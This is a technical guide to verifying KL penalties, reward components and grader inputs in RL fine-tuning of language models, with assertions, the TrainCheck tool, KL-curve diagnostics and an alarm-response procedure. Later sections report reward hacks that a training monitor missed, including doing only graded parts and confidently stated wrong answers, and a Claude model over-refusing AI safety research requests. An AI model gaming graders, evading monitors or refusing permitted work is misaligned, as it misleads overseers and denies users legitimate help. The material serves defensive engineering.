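A safety term that works in tests on a small model can still be disabled in the real run by the full configuration, by splitting the weights across many GPUs or by a restart. An *invariant* is a statement that must hold at every step of a correct run, such as "the reference weights have not changed". The training code can check invariants and stop the first time one fails, so nobody has to interpret a training curve to notice the problem.

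Most of the examples below come from Hugging Face's 2026 GRPO trainer for TRL. Other libraries need the same checks in different places.

### The KL coefficient and the reference model

The check on β has to read the value that the loss function uses. TRL copies β from the configuration into the trainer at startup and, if Liger-Kernel is on, passes another copy to Liger-Kernel's loss object. If a controller later changed only the trainer's copy, Liger-Kernel's loss would keep using the old value. TRL doesn't pass `use_bias_correction_kl` to Liger-Kernel, so turning that setting on appears to have no effect when Liger-Kernel computes the loss.

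It is better to check the batch for reference log-probabilities than to check that a reference model exists. TRL sets `ref_model` to `None` when β is zero, but also when the policy has an adapter, so requiring a `ref_model` would stop correct adapter runs. TRL puts reference log-probabilities in the batch only if the reference pass has run. They should be present, finite and free of gradients.

The optimiser should contain the weights that the run is meant to train and none of the reference weights. If TRL continues training an existing adapter, the reference copy named `ref` sits inside the policy's own network, so the check has to look for it by name. A check for reference weights alone would have missed the case in Jiang and colleagues' study where a user created the optimiser too early and it held old weights that the model no longer used.

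Some distributed optimisers keep their own copies of the weights, so comparing memory addresses proves nothing. The check can instead compare weights before and after the first update with a nonzero learning rate, which should change the policy's weights but not the reference model's.

The policy and the reference model should also not share memory. With adapters, they share the base weights on purpose, so this check covers only the weights being trained.

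A weight hash, a short fingerprint computed from all the weights, can confirm that the reference model is the intended one. Someone has to compute the expected hash beforehand from the saved starting model, including any adapter. If the trainer instead computes it from the model it has just loaded, a wrong model will match its own hash. This check catches the PEFT loading mistake, which the KL divergence can't reveal.

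The other check is that the weights stay the same during the run. For a model with 7 billion parameters (about 14 gigabytes), a standard cryptographic hash on a CPU might take around ten seconds, which is fine at startup but slow for every step. A GPU that reads 2,000 gigabytes per second can read the weights in about 7 milliseconds, so a simpler checksum on the GPU is practical at every step.

The checksum should treat the weights' bits as integers, because floating-point sums can vary with the order of addition and cause false alarms. Multiplying each integer by a number that depends on its position lets the checksum detect rearranged weights, such as a transposed matrix.

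The training code should also check that dropout is off during the reference pass. PyTorch's documentation for its GRPO loss advises keeping the model in evaluation mode, which turns dropout off, and calls a mismatch between modes a common cause of instability. TRL can remove dropout while leaving the policy in training mode, so a check on the mode alone could stop a correct run. A check that works in both libraries is to run the reference pass twice on the same short response and compare the results.

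### Recomputing the penalty

If the penalty is in the reward, the total reward for each rollout should equal the task reward minus β times the KL estimate. Separate code can recompute this total from the saved log-probabilities, without running either model again, and compare it with the total used in training. It should take the task reward directly from the grader. This check would have caught OpenAI's 2019 sign error on the first batch, but a check that read the task reward after the sign flip would have missed it.

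The tolerance should be relative to the penalty, not the total. Suppose the task reward is 1 and β times KL is 0.00002. A check that accepts differences of 0.1% of the total will pass even when the penalty is missing. The check can avoid this by subtracting the total from the task reward and comparing the result with the expected penalty. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding would change this penalty by less than 1%.

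When the KL penalty is part of the loss, the loss should equal its reward part plus β times the KL estimate. Logged averages allow only a rough check of this. For example, in the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, β times the final KL reading was about 2% higher than the reported loss.

The gap can be much larger when responses differ in length. TRL's KL metric averages over all tokens, while its original GRPO loss averages within each response first. If a 100-token response has a KL estimate of 0.01 per token and a 900-token response has 0.03, the metric is 0.028 but the loss uses 0.020. The recomputation therefore has to average the same way the loss does.

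Verma describes a bug in verl that affects responses with no end-of-text token. The code counted their padding as real tokens, which distorted the KL term, the advantages and the loss. Checking that the mask leaves out every padding token would catch this. But if a tokenizer has no padding token, TRL uses the end-of-text token instead, so the check must allow the mask to include one real end-of-text token per response.

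Recomputing the penalty does not catch every fault. If the reference log-probabilities came from the wrong model, both calculations would use the same wrong numbers and agree. Using the k1 estimator in the loss would also pass the check, since its value is right and only its gradient is wrong.

### Missing rewards that count as zero

The missing-reward trap that Verma lists begins when a reward function returns `None`. TRL deliberately allows this so that a run can mix tasks. For example, a function that grades code can return `None` for a mathematics problem. TRL converts `None` to NaN and leaves it out when it adds up the rewards.

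Leaving out a value has the same effect as adding zero. A missing reward on a scale from 0 to 1 therefore counts as the worst score and can't benefit the policy, while a missing deduction counts as the best score.

Suppose a harm classifier fails on response A in a group of four and its wrapper returns `None`. The advantages below leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Response | Task reward | Harm deduction | Advantage with the deduction | Advantage if A's deduction is missing |
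| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: correct but harmful | 1 | −0.9 | −0.175 | 0.5 |
| B: correct and harmless | 1 | 0 | 0.725 | 0.5 |
| C: wrong and harmless | 0 | 0 | −0.275 | −0.5 |
| D: wrong and harmless | 0 | 0 | −0.275 | −0.5 |

The missing value turns A's advantage from negative to positive, so training makes the harmful response more likely. The dashboard would also look better, because TRL's logged average skips missing values and would show an average deduction of 0 instead of −0.225 for this group. TRL warns about missing rewards only when every reward function returns `None` for the same rollout, so it would not warn here, where the task reward is present.

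TRL can also normalise each reward function's scores separately before adding them up. A missing value then counts as the group's average score for that function, which is still too high for a harmful response.

Verma recommends requiring every reward function to return a number and treating `None` as a fatal error during development. The same rule makes sense in production for a safety deduction. The declaration can list the tasks on which other functions may return `None`. The check has to wrap the reward function itself, because TRL converts `None` to NaN as soon as the function returns.

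Checking the type of the returned reward isn't enough. The documentation page *reward func* has an example called `safe_reward`, which catches any error in the scoring code, prints a message and returns 0.0. A type check would accept that value. If the function computes a deduction, every crash removes the deduction. A safer wrapper would raise the error again, or retry and, if the retry fails, leave the whole group out of training, up to a declared limit on skipped groups.

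Each component also needs an allowed range. If the harm deduction must lie between −1 and 0, a range check catches a flipped sign as soon as the classifier gives a nonzero score. It also catches a classifier that starts scoring from 0 to 100. A range check would not have caught the 2019 sign error, because a reward model's scores can normally be positive or negative.

A deduction that is always 0 passes both checks. To catch it, the run can periodically send a known harmful response through the live classifier, without training on that response, and require a deduction close to −1.

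### What the graders receive

TRL gives custom reward functions the whole response as both text and token IDs. A developer who removes the reasoning from the text may forget that the IDs still contain it.

A check that searches the grader's input for the markers around the reasoning is unreliable. For some models, TRL drops special tokens when it decodes responses. If the tokenizer treats the reasoning markers as special tokens, decoding removes them. The code that strips the reasoning would then find no markers, and the check would pass with the reasoning still in the grader's input.

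A stronger check builds the grader's expected input separately and requires the actual input to match it exactly. It finds the answer in the original token IDs, which still contain the markers, and inserts the prompt and answer into the grader's template. If the reasoning has no closing marker, the expected answer is empty. The comparison should come just before the call to the grader, after all other changes to the text.

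The check compares only strings, so it can run on every rollout. This helps catch faults as rare as the smaller one in Claude Opus 4.6.

A new chat template can change the markers. Verma recommends recording hashes of the chat template and the tokenizer file for every run. The trainer can compare the hashes with the expected values at startup.

### The full set of assertions

The costs below are rough estimates for full fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion parameters, not measurements.

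| Assertion | When it runs | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β in the loss function matches the declaration | Startup and every step | Negligible |
| Reference log-probabilities are present, finite and free of gradients | Every step | Negligible |
| Reference model is the intended one | Startup and every restart | About 10 seconds |
| Reference weights have not changed | Every step | About 10 milliseconds |
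| Optimiser holds the policy's weights and none of the reference's | Startup and every restart | Under a second |
| Policy and reference share no trained weights in memory | Startup and every restart | Under a second |
| Total reward equals task reward minus β times KL | Every step | A few milliseconds |
| Every reward component is a number within its range | Every rollout | Negligible |
| Grader input contains only the prompt and the answer | Every call to a grader | Negligible |

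The pseudocode assumes that the penalty is in the reward and that a permitted reset copies the whole policy into the reference model just before the step's checks.

```python
def require(ok, message):
    if not ok:
        raise SafetyCheckError(message)

# At startup and after every restart
expected = saved_hash()    # from the starting model or the last permitted reset
require(weight_hash(ref) == expected, "wrong reference model")
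require(optimizer_weights == trained_weights, "wrong weights in optimizer")
require(not share_memory(ref, trained_weights), "shared weights")

# At every step, after any reset
if step in declaration.reset_steps:
    expected = weight_hash(policy)
    save_hash(expected)
require(weight_hash(ref) == expected, "unexpected reference weights")
beta = declaration.beta(step)
require(loss.beta == beta, "wrong beta")
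require(finite(ref_logps) and not ref_logps.requires_grad, "bad reference pass")

for rollout in batch:
    # Just before the call to the grader
    require(rollout.grader_input == template(rollout.prompt, rollout.answer),
            "unexpected text in grader input")
    # After grading, before computing advantages
    for name, value in rollout.reward_parts:
        low, high = declaration.ranges[name]
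        require(is_number(value) and low <= value <= high, name)
    penalty = rollout.task_reward - rollout.total_reward
    require(close(penalty, beta * recompute_kl(rollout)), "wrong penalty")
```

After a permitted reset, the check still runs but uses a new expected hash. At step 500 of the sample declaration, the reference must match the policy exactly, so the code catches a reset that copied the wrong weights or never happened. If a reset moves the reference only part of the way toward the policy, the code computes the expected hash by applying the declared mixing rule to the old reference and the policy. When a controller adjusts β, `declaration.beta(step)` applies the controller's rule to the recorded divergence and enforces the lower limit.

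The code raises errors explicitly instead of using `assert`, because Python ignores `assert` statements when run with the `-O` option, which would silently disable every check. Logging the number of checks run at each step helps reveal checks that were skipped for other reasons. In a distributed run, the GPUs should also share their check results before the optimiser's update, so that they all stop together if any check fails.

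### How TrainCheck infers its own checks

Someone has to think of and write each of these assertions. TrainCheck, a tool by Jiang and colleagues, instead infers assertions from training runs believed to be correct.

1. **Record a good run.** TrainCheck wraps the training framework's functions and logs each call with its inputs and outputs. It also logs changes to the model and the optimiser, storing a hash of each tensor instead of its values. Each record includes its context, such as the iteration and the GPU.
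2. **Propose rules.** TrainCheck fills in five templates. Two variables always match, one event always happens during another, certain calls happen in a fixed order, a function's arguments stay the same or always differ between calls, or a function's output meets some condition. One such rule is that the optimiser's update step must change the model's weights.
3. **Test the rules.** It searches the log for cases where each proposed rule holds and cases where it fails.
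4. **Add preconditions.** It looks for conditions that are true whenever the rule holds and false whenever it fails. If it finds none, it discards the rule.
5. **Check a new run.** It logs only what the selected rules need, tests each rule when its precondition is true, and reports violations along with the relevant records.

The fault in BLOOM's training shows why preconditions matter. Most of BLOOM's layers were split across GPUs, but each GPU kept a full copy of the small normalisation layers. A bug clipped the gradients of those layers on only the first GPU, so the copies drifted apart. A rule that weights should match across GPUs catches this bug. In the log of a good run, however, that rule failed 38 times for every time it held, because most weights were split and were supposed to differ. A tool that kept only rules that usually hold would have dropped it. From a run on only two GPUs,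 TrainCheck inferred the precondition that the rule applies to weights that are not split. In a reproduction of the bug, the faulty clipping began in the second iteration and TrainCheck reported it in the third.

### What TrainCheck caught and missed

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, six from their earlier study and 14 new ones. TrainCheck detected 18, each within one iteration of the fault taking effect. Its reports identified the exact cause of ten errors and pointed close to the cause of the other eight. Methods that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient norm together detected only two errors, both cases where the model had stopped learning completely. TrainCheck also helped find six previously unknown bugs.

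The researchers measured false alarms on 63 training programs without known bugs. The false positive rate was below 2% when TrainCheck learned from five or six programs, and below 5% when it learned from two or three. Alarms can be less reliable when the new run differs a lot from the runs TrainCheck learned from. In one real bug investigation, the researchers applied rules from a graph network to a language model. TrainCheck reported 100 violations, and only 52 were related to the bug. The others were easy to dismiss, such as alarms that the language model never called a function it doesn't use.

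Checking 100 TrainCheck rules usually slowed training by less than 2%. The largest slowdown was 1.6-fold, on a toy model whose steps are so short that any logging slows them noticeably. Learning the rules can take up to 38 hours for the largest logs, but this happens before the run. Six programs can produce about 3,000 rules, which the researchers cut to 100, so a team using TrainCheck has to decide which rules to keep.

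One of the two errors that TrainCheck missed made training stop early because the code miscalculated the total number of steps. The other was in a checkpoint-saving function that built a faulty copy of the model's weights. Both involved values that TrainCheck doesn't track. It tracks the model, the optimiser and function calls, but not ordinary Python numbers or a function's local variables, because tracking those would slow training too much.

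### Whether inferred rules would cover a KL penalty

In TRL, β is an ordinary Python number and the KL estimate is a local variable in the function that computes the loss, which are the two kinds of value that TrainCheck missed. If β were 0.0004 instead of 0.04, the trainer would make the same calls in the same order, so the log would probably contain nothing that violates a rule. TrainCheck also can't check that the total reward equals the task reward minus β times KL, because it stores tensors as hashes.

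TrainCheck is more likely to catch faults that change which functions run. TRL skips the reference pass when β is zero, and a rule learned from a run with the penalty on could require that pass. TrainCheck also records which Python context managers are active, so it might detect a reference pass that runs without the code that switches the adapter off. Checking that weights match across GPUs could reveal a damaged reference model on one of them. These are inferences from how the tool works, and nobody appears to have tested them.

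TrainCheck also has gaps in its coverage of training code optimized for speed. It interferes with `torch.compile`, PyTorch's tool for speeding up models, and can't inspect components written in lower-level languages.

The choice of runs to learn from matters even more. TrainCheck treats whatever happened in those runs as correct, so it can't reveal a fault that was already present in them. Jiang and colleagues learned their rules from official examples, but the quick-start script in Hugging Face's TRL documentation leaves the penalty off, so rules learned from it would not require a reference pass. A team would need to learn from runs with the penalty on, after testing the code with the metamorphic tests described earlier.

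The variety of the examples also matters. One of the 18 detected errors involved a model design that only one of 15 official DeepSpeed examples used, so rules from a random selection of examples would usually have missed it. Across all 18 errors, the average detection rate was 76% with five randomly chosen examples and 91% with two runs of the same program under different settings. A team that trains many similar models will therefore get the best rules from its own verified runs.

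A team should write the safety assertions by hand and could use TrainCheck to look for faults elsewhere in the training code. *TTrace* (2025) describes another tool for finding such faults. Before the real run, the tool compares a distributed training program with a trusted reference program and helps locate any difference. It has to distinguish bugs from rounding errors, which can be large in low-precision formats.

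TrainCheck's test programs include language modelling and image classification, but its paper lists no RL fine-tuning run. No published test of a similar tool on RL fine-tuning was found either, although one may exist in the RL literature. The closest evidence is Gou and Lu's step-by-step comparison of records on simulated control tasks.

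## Monitoring a run and responding to an alarm

Assertions only catch faults that someone thought to check for. A KL penalty with the right value but the wrong gradient would pass every assertion in the last section, so someone still has to watch the run's metrics and know which unusual readings matter.

### A healthy KL curve

Lambert's example of a healthy KL curve comes from a public run that trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model with GRPO on verifiable rewards. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated. The run had β = 0, meaning no KL penalty, so a healthy-looking curve doesn't show whether a penalty is working.

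The level of the curve is hard to judge without knowing the units. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* recommends keeping the divergence between 0 and 10. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) discarded runs that ended above 20, because larger values tended to come with repetitive reward hacking. Both figures are for PPO in TRL, which adds up the divergence over a whole response, whereas TRL's GRPO trainer logs the average per token. On 400-token responses, a GRPO reading of 0.05 is equivalent to a total of 20, the paper's cutoff.

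### Readings that need an explanation

| KL curve | Possible faults | Innocent causes | First check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly zero after many updates | The trainer compares the policy with itself, or the optimiser isn't changing the policy | The learning rate is still close to zero, or the display rounds small values | Compare the policy's weights with the starting weights |
| Below zero on average | Generation settings distort the sampling, or the sampling engine has old weights | Chance in a small batch, if the metric uses k1 | Average over many batches |
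| Rising without limit | The penalty is missing, too weak or has the wrong gradient | β is 0 on purpose, or the task requires large changes | Evaluate on held-out tasks |
| Jump upwards on resuming | Wrong reference model, prompt template or mask | A new mix of prompts | Check the reference model's hash |
| Drop to zero on resuming | The trainer loaded the checkpoint as the reference | A planned reset | Check the declaration |

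A flat zero can also occur when every response to a prompt gets the same reward, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. Hugging Face documents a TRL metric, `frac_reward_zero_std`, that gives the share of samples for which this happens.

A rising divergence curve is more worrying when other measurements get worse. Verma describes a failure in which the divergence grows without limit and the reward keeps rising while scores on held-out tasks fall. A penalty that is too weak causes this failure, which typically appears between steps 100 and 300. Verma suggests a β of at least 0.001, and prefers raising β or stopping the run earlier over resetting the reference model.

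A curve that stays below zero is itself a problem if the penalty is in the reward, because subtracting a negative penalty gives the policy a bonus. Hugging Face traces this to generation settings that stop the model from sampling purely from its own distribution. One is a minimum length, which blocks the end-of-text token until the response is long enough. Suppose that at some position the reference model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.99. The generator has to pick another token, and if both models divide the remaining probability in the same proportions, k1 for the token it picks is log(0.01/0.5), or −3.9. At β = 0.05, the policy gets a bonus of about 0.2 for that one token. Hugging Face warns that exploiting such a bonus can be much easier than learning the task, and recommends generating without a minimum length, top-k sampling or top-p sampling.

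Top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a total probability p, can raise the measured divergence. If the trainer applies the filter to the policy's log-probabilities but not to the reference model's, a p of 0.9 can add as much as 0.105 nats per token even when the two models are identical. NeMo RL avoids this problem by calculating the divergence from unfiltered log-probabilities, according to NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL*.

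Old weights in the sampling engine also produce a negative reading. If the engine samples from a distribution q, the average of k1 is

KL(q‖π_ref) − KL(q‖π_θ)

When the engine has the current weights, q is close to π_θ and the second term almost vanishes. If the engine still has the starting weights, q is close to π_ref, the first term almost vanishes, and the average becomes more negative as the policy trains. Verma lists a TRL bug of this kind, in which vLLM did not receive the new weights after waking from its memory-saving sleep mode. The reward stayed flat, and there was no warning. A k3 metric, as in TRL's GRPO trainer, can't go negative, so it would rise as it does in a normal run.

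### When the sampling engine and the trainer disagree

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the mismatch between the sampling engine's and the trainer's probabilities from the change caused by training. For a given token, let q be the sampling engine's probability, p the trainer's probability at sampling time, and π_θ the trainer's current probability. The mismatch ratio is p/q and the update ratio is π_θ/p. On a fresh batch, the update ratio is 1 however large the mismatch is, so a dashboard needs to show both ratios.

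NVIDIA gives rough thresholds for mismatch. One metric is the average factor by which the two probabilities differ. A steep climb past 1–2% usually means a problem with how the weights are being updated, while a very spiky curve can mean a bug in the sampling engine or in the code that copies weights to it. NVIDIA considers a KL divergence below 0.001 between the two engines acceptable.

A single token can push the average past that threshold. In NVIDIA's example, vLLM gave a rare token a log-probability of about −5 and the trainer gave it about −15. For that token, k3 is about 9 in one direction and about 22,015 in the other. In a batch of 500,000 tokens, the larger value alone would add 0.044 to the average. A single token can also inflate the k3 estimate of divergence from the reference model, so the largest per-token values are worth checking before treating a spike as drift.

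Mismatch can also make a run collapse. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) built a sampling engine that matches the trainer exactly, used it as a baseline, and found that mismatch alone is a significant factor in triggering collapse. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that the mismatch changes during training and that smaller updates suppress it. A collapse with a sharply rising KL curve therefore doesn't prove that the penalty failed.

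Compressing the sampling model makes the mismatch much worse. When Verma generated rollouts with 4-bit weights, 18.6% of the token ratios fell outside 0.8 to 1.2, and the trainer clipped them without a warning. Generation was also about 5% slower. Teams can monitor the mismatch without changing the loss. The *Training-Inference-Mismatch* page for Swift, another open-source training library, describes a setting that only logs the mismatch metrics.

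### A loss of zero that was a false alarm

The forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* shows how a correct reading can look like a fault. A user trained an adapter on 961 examples and saw a loss of 0.0 in every log entry until the end, when the trainer reported 0.0000217. The loss consisted only of the KL term, which was so small that the log rounded it to zero.

The nonzero gradient norm, which the respondent took as proof that the model was training, shows that the weights were changing but not that the model was getting better. The reward averaged 1.72 over the first ten log entries and 1.71 over the last ten. The gradient norm also doesn't separate the penalty's gradient from the reward's.

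The same loss of zero could now indicate a real problem. The user's script leaves β unset, so under TRL's current default it would run with the KL penalty off and still log a loss of zero. The only difference on the dashboard would be the missing KL curve.

### What an adaptive β reveals

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that raises β when the divergence is above its target and lowers β when it is below, by at most 2% per update. They added it because runs with the same β could end at very different divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. According to Lambert, developers have mostly gone back to a small fixed β or no penalty, and TRL has removed its controller.

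In a run that uses a controller to adjust β, the controller holds the divergence near the target, so a fault may show up in β instead. β normally falls at first, because the divergence starts at zero, and then settles. If β keeps falling, the divergence the controller measures never reaches the target, and β shrinks tenfold every 114 updates. The trainer may be comparing the policy with itself, someone may have set a target of 10 nats per response for a metric that averages per token, or the target may be too high.

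If β keeps rising, the divergence is staying above the target despite the growing penalty. β grows tenfold about every 116 updates, so after 350 updates it is about 1,000 times its starting value. A working penalty that large should visibly affect the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) shows a PPO run with an adaptive β in which the reward began to drop midway because the KL term had come to dominate it. If β has risen a thousandfold without lowering the reward or the divergence, the penalty is probably not reaching the weights. If the rise has lowered both, the target is probably too strict.

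### Stronger evidence than the logged KL

The trainer calculates its KL metric from the same reference model, inputs and mask as the penalty, so a fault in any of them affects both. Tang and Munos showed that even an accurate KL estimate can have a gradient that doesn't restrain the policy. Three other measurements give better evidence, though each takes more work than the last.

The cheapest is to measure the divergence with separate code. Every few hundred steps, a program loads the latest checkpoint and a stored copy of the starting model, and generates responses to a fixed set of prompts with plain sampling. At each position it adds up the divergence over the whole vocabulary:

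Σ_v π_θ(v) · log(π_θ(v)/π_ref(v))

This is exact for that position and never negative, so there is no need to choose between k1, k2 and k3. The program should have its own code for templates and masks. If its result differs from the trainer's, in the same units, by more than sampling noise, one of them has the wrong reference, input or mask. If the values for individual responses have a standard deviation of 5 nats, the average over 256 responses has a standard error of about 0.3 nats. The measurement shows how far the policy has moved, but not whether the penalty is limiting that movement.

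The team can test whether the penalty restrains the model by measuring the penalty's average gradient. They take a checkpoint that has already drifted, give every response the same task reward, and average the gradient over many batches without updating the weights. With k1 in the loss, the average shrinks towards zero. In a large model the noise can hide this, so it helps to split the batches into two halves and compare the directions of their average gradients. If the noise in one batch is ten times as large as a working penalty's true gradient, the cosine similarity between the halves would be about 0.5 with 100 batches in each and 0.91 with 1,000. With k1 in the loss, it would stay near zero.

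A penalty that consistently pushes the wrong way, such as k3 in the reward, would also give a high similarity. To rule this out, the team can train a copy of the checkpoint for a few steps on the penalty alone and check that the separately measured divergence falls.

The most direct test is a short paired run. The team trains twice from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts and random seed, once with the declared β and once with ten times that value. The larger β should keep the policy closer to the reference model. If the policy diverges from the reference equally in both runs, the penalty isn't reaching the weights or the reward is overwhelming it. If the larger β consistently gives a larger divergence across repeated pairs, the penalty's sign is probably wrong.

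Published comparisons suggest what else to expect. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, found that human ratings were poor at KL coefficients of 0 and 2 and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. Lambert reports that in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Results vary between seeds, so one pair of runs isn't enough. Three pairs of 100-step runs total 600 steps, 30% of the 2,000-step run in the sample declaration, so a team might save this test for a smaller model or a serious alarm.

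### How much monitors catch

Labs also have language models read training transcripts for signs of misbehaviour. Anthropic tested a key component of its training monitor for Claude Mythos Preview on a set of realistic reward hacks. The component flagged about 90% of the hacks often enough that Anthropic would have rated them severe if they had appeared in training. It also reliably detected several datasets from earlier research that are known to cause broader misalignment.

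The misses are informative. The monitor classed one attempted hack, which used a tool in an unsupported way, as inefficient tool use. It didn't reliably catch some hacks in which the model did only the part of the task that would be graded, or one in which it stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. It also missed a hack that the prompt had described as permissible. (Developers sometimes add such prompts so that a model that learns to hack doesn't generalise to worse behaviour.)

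The monitor caught 90% of known hacks, but its recall on kinds of hack that nobody has thought of could be much lower. The test measured only recall, so it doesn't show how often the monitor flags behaviour that isn't a hack. This kind of monitor also doesn't replace the checks on safety terms, because a transcript can look normal when β is zero or when a grader has read the reasoning.

A large dataset of training runs shows why recall should be reported with a false-alarm rate. In *Deep4ge*, Jahan (2026) repaired 59 small neural network programs from Stack Overflow and then inserted 27 kinds of fault. The dataset has 14,227 runs, of which 9,845 are faulty, with 30 measurements per epoch, including losses, gradients and activations.

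Jahan then trained classifiers to tell faulty runs from correct ones and tested them on programs excluded from training. Because 69% of the runs are faulty, labelling every run as faulty gives perfect recall and an F1 score (which combines recall with precision) of 0.818. A random forest given data from the final epoch scored 0.816. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.150 with the final epoch and 0.227 with the whole run. Regularisation faults, the category most like a missing KL penalty, were among the hardest to distinguish using the loss curve.

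These results may be too optimistic for safety terms. Jahan dropped inserted faults that didn't significantly change a program's accuracy, so the dataset leaves out many of the faults that are hardest to notice. It also has no transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, so the exact scores are weak evidence about RL fine-tuning. Still, the results suggest that a classifier trained on ordinary training metrics would be a weak alarm.

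### How many transcripts to read

Reading a random sample of grader inputs can catch a chain-of-thought leak if the leak is common enough. For Anthropic's 8% exposure, the chance that 100 samples would all miss the leak is 0.92^100, or about 0.0002, which supports Redwood Research's view that such an audit would probably have worked. For a fault that affects 0.01% of episodes, Anthropic's upper limit for its smaller exposure, the same audit would catch it only about 1% of the time.

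| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 29,956 |

The table assumes that the reader recognises every affected sample. Someone who recognises half of them needs about twice as many.

Sampling from the part of a run where a fault is concentrated can reduce the number of samples needed to find it. Anthropic's smaller exposure was concentrated late in training. If all the affected episodes were in the last tenth of a run, sampling only from that tenth would raise their share from 0.01% to 0.1% and cut the samples needed from about 30,000 to about 3,000. But the team would have to guess which part to sample, so software that checks every grader input is a better defence against rare faults.

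### What to do when an alarm goes off

1. Stop the run. A failed assertion should do this automatically. If the alarm is only an odd curve, pausing for the single-batch tests costs little, and a run that continues overnight can learn a lot from a faulty objective.

2. Keep the checkpoints. Training code often deletes old ones to save space. Verma recommends keeping only two on the training disk, because a full disk can crash the run, and copying checkpoints to separate storage. Without those copies, the last sound checkpoint may be gone before anyone notices the fault. The team should also save the optimiser's state, the rollouts, the grader inputs, the settings and the library versions.

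3. Date the fault. The team repeats the failed check on earlier checkpoints, using the code and settings from that time. If the fault stayed on once it began, testing the middle checkpoint and halving the range each time finds the start among 64 checkpoints in six tests. A fault that comes and goes, such as one in a single environment, requires a search through the logs. The date narrows down which code change, restart or new dataset was responsible.

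The team should then fix the cause rather than train the model until the alarm stops. When a Claude model refused too many requests about AI safety research, Anthropic traced this to an imbalance between existing datasets, which made the model refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. It confirmed that those features caused refusals and corrected the balance, without training on AI safety research requests. Anthropic also doesn't train directly against its monitors, so that they remain an independent check.

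4. Scan earlier runs. Any run with the same code, environment or library version may have the same fault. OpenAI's scan of past runs, described by Redwood Research, found the exposure in several models. The team should also list later models that learned from an affected model's outputs, since they may have inherited its behaviour.

5. Rerun from the last sound checkpoint, or justify in writing why not. Switching the term back on and continuing isn't equivalent, because the policy may keep a rewarded habit that it learned while the term was off. In a 2,000-step run, a fault that began at step 1,500 means repeating a quarter of the training, while one that began at step 100 means repeating 95% of it. If the team decides against a rerun, it should say how large an effect its tests could have detected, and someone other than the run lead should approve the decision.

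6. Disclose the fault. People who evaluate or deploy the model need to know first, because they may be relying on the term that failed. For a released model, the developer should publish which models and training tasks were affected, what share of episodes, what tests of the effect found and what remains unknown. An account of how the fault arose and how someone found it would help other developers look for it in their own code.
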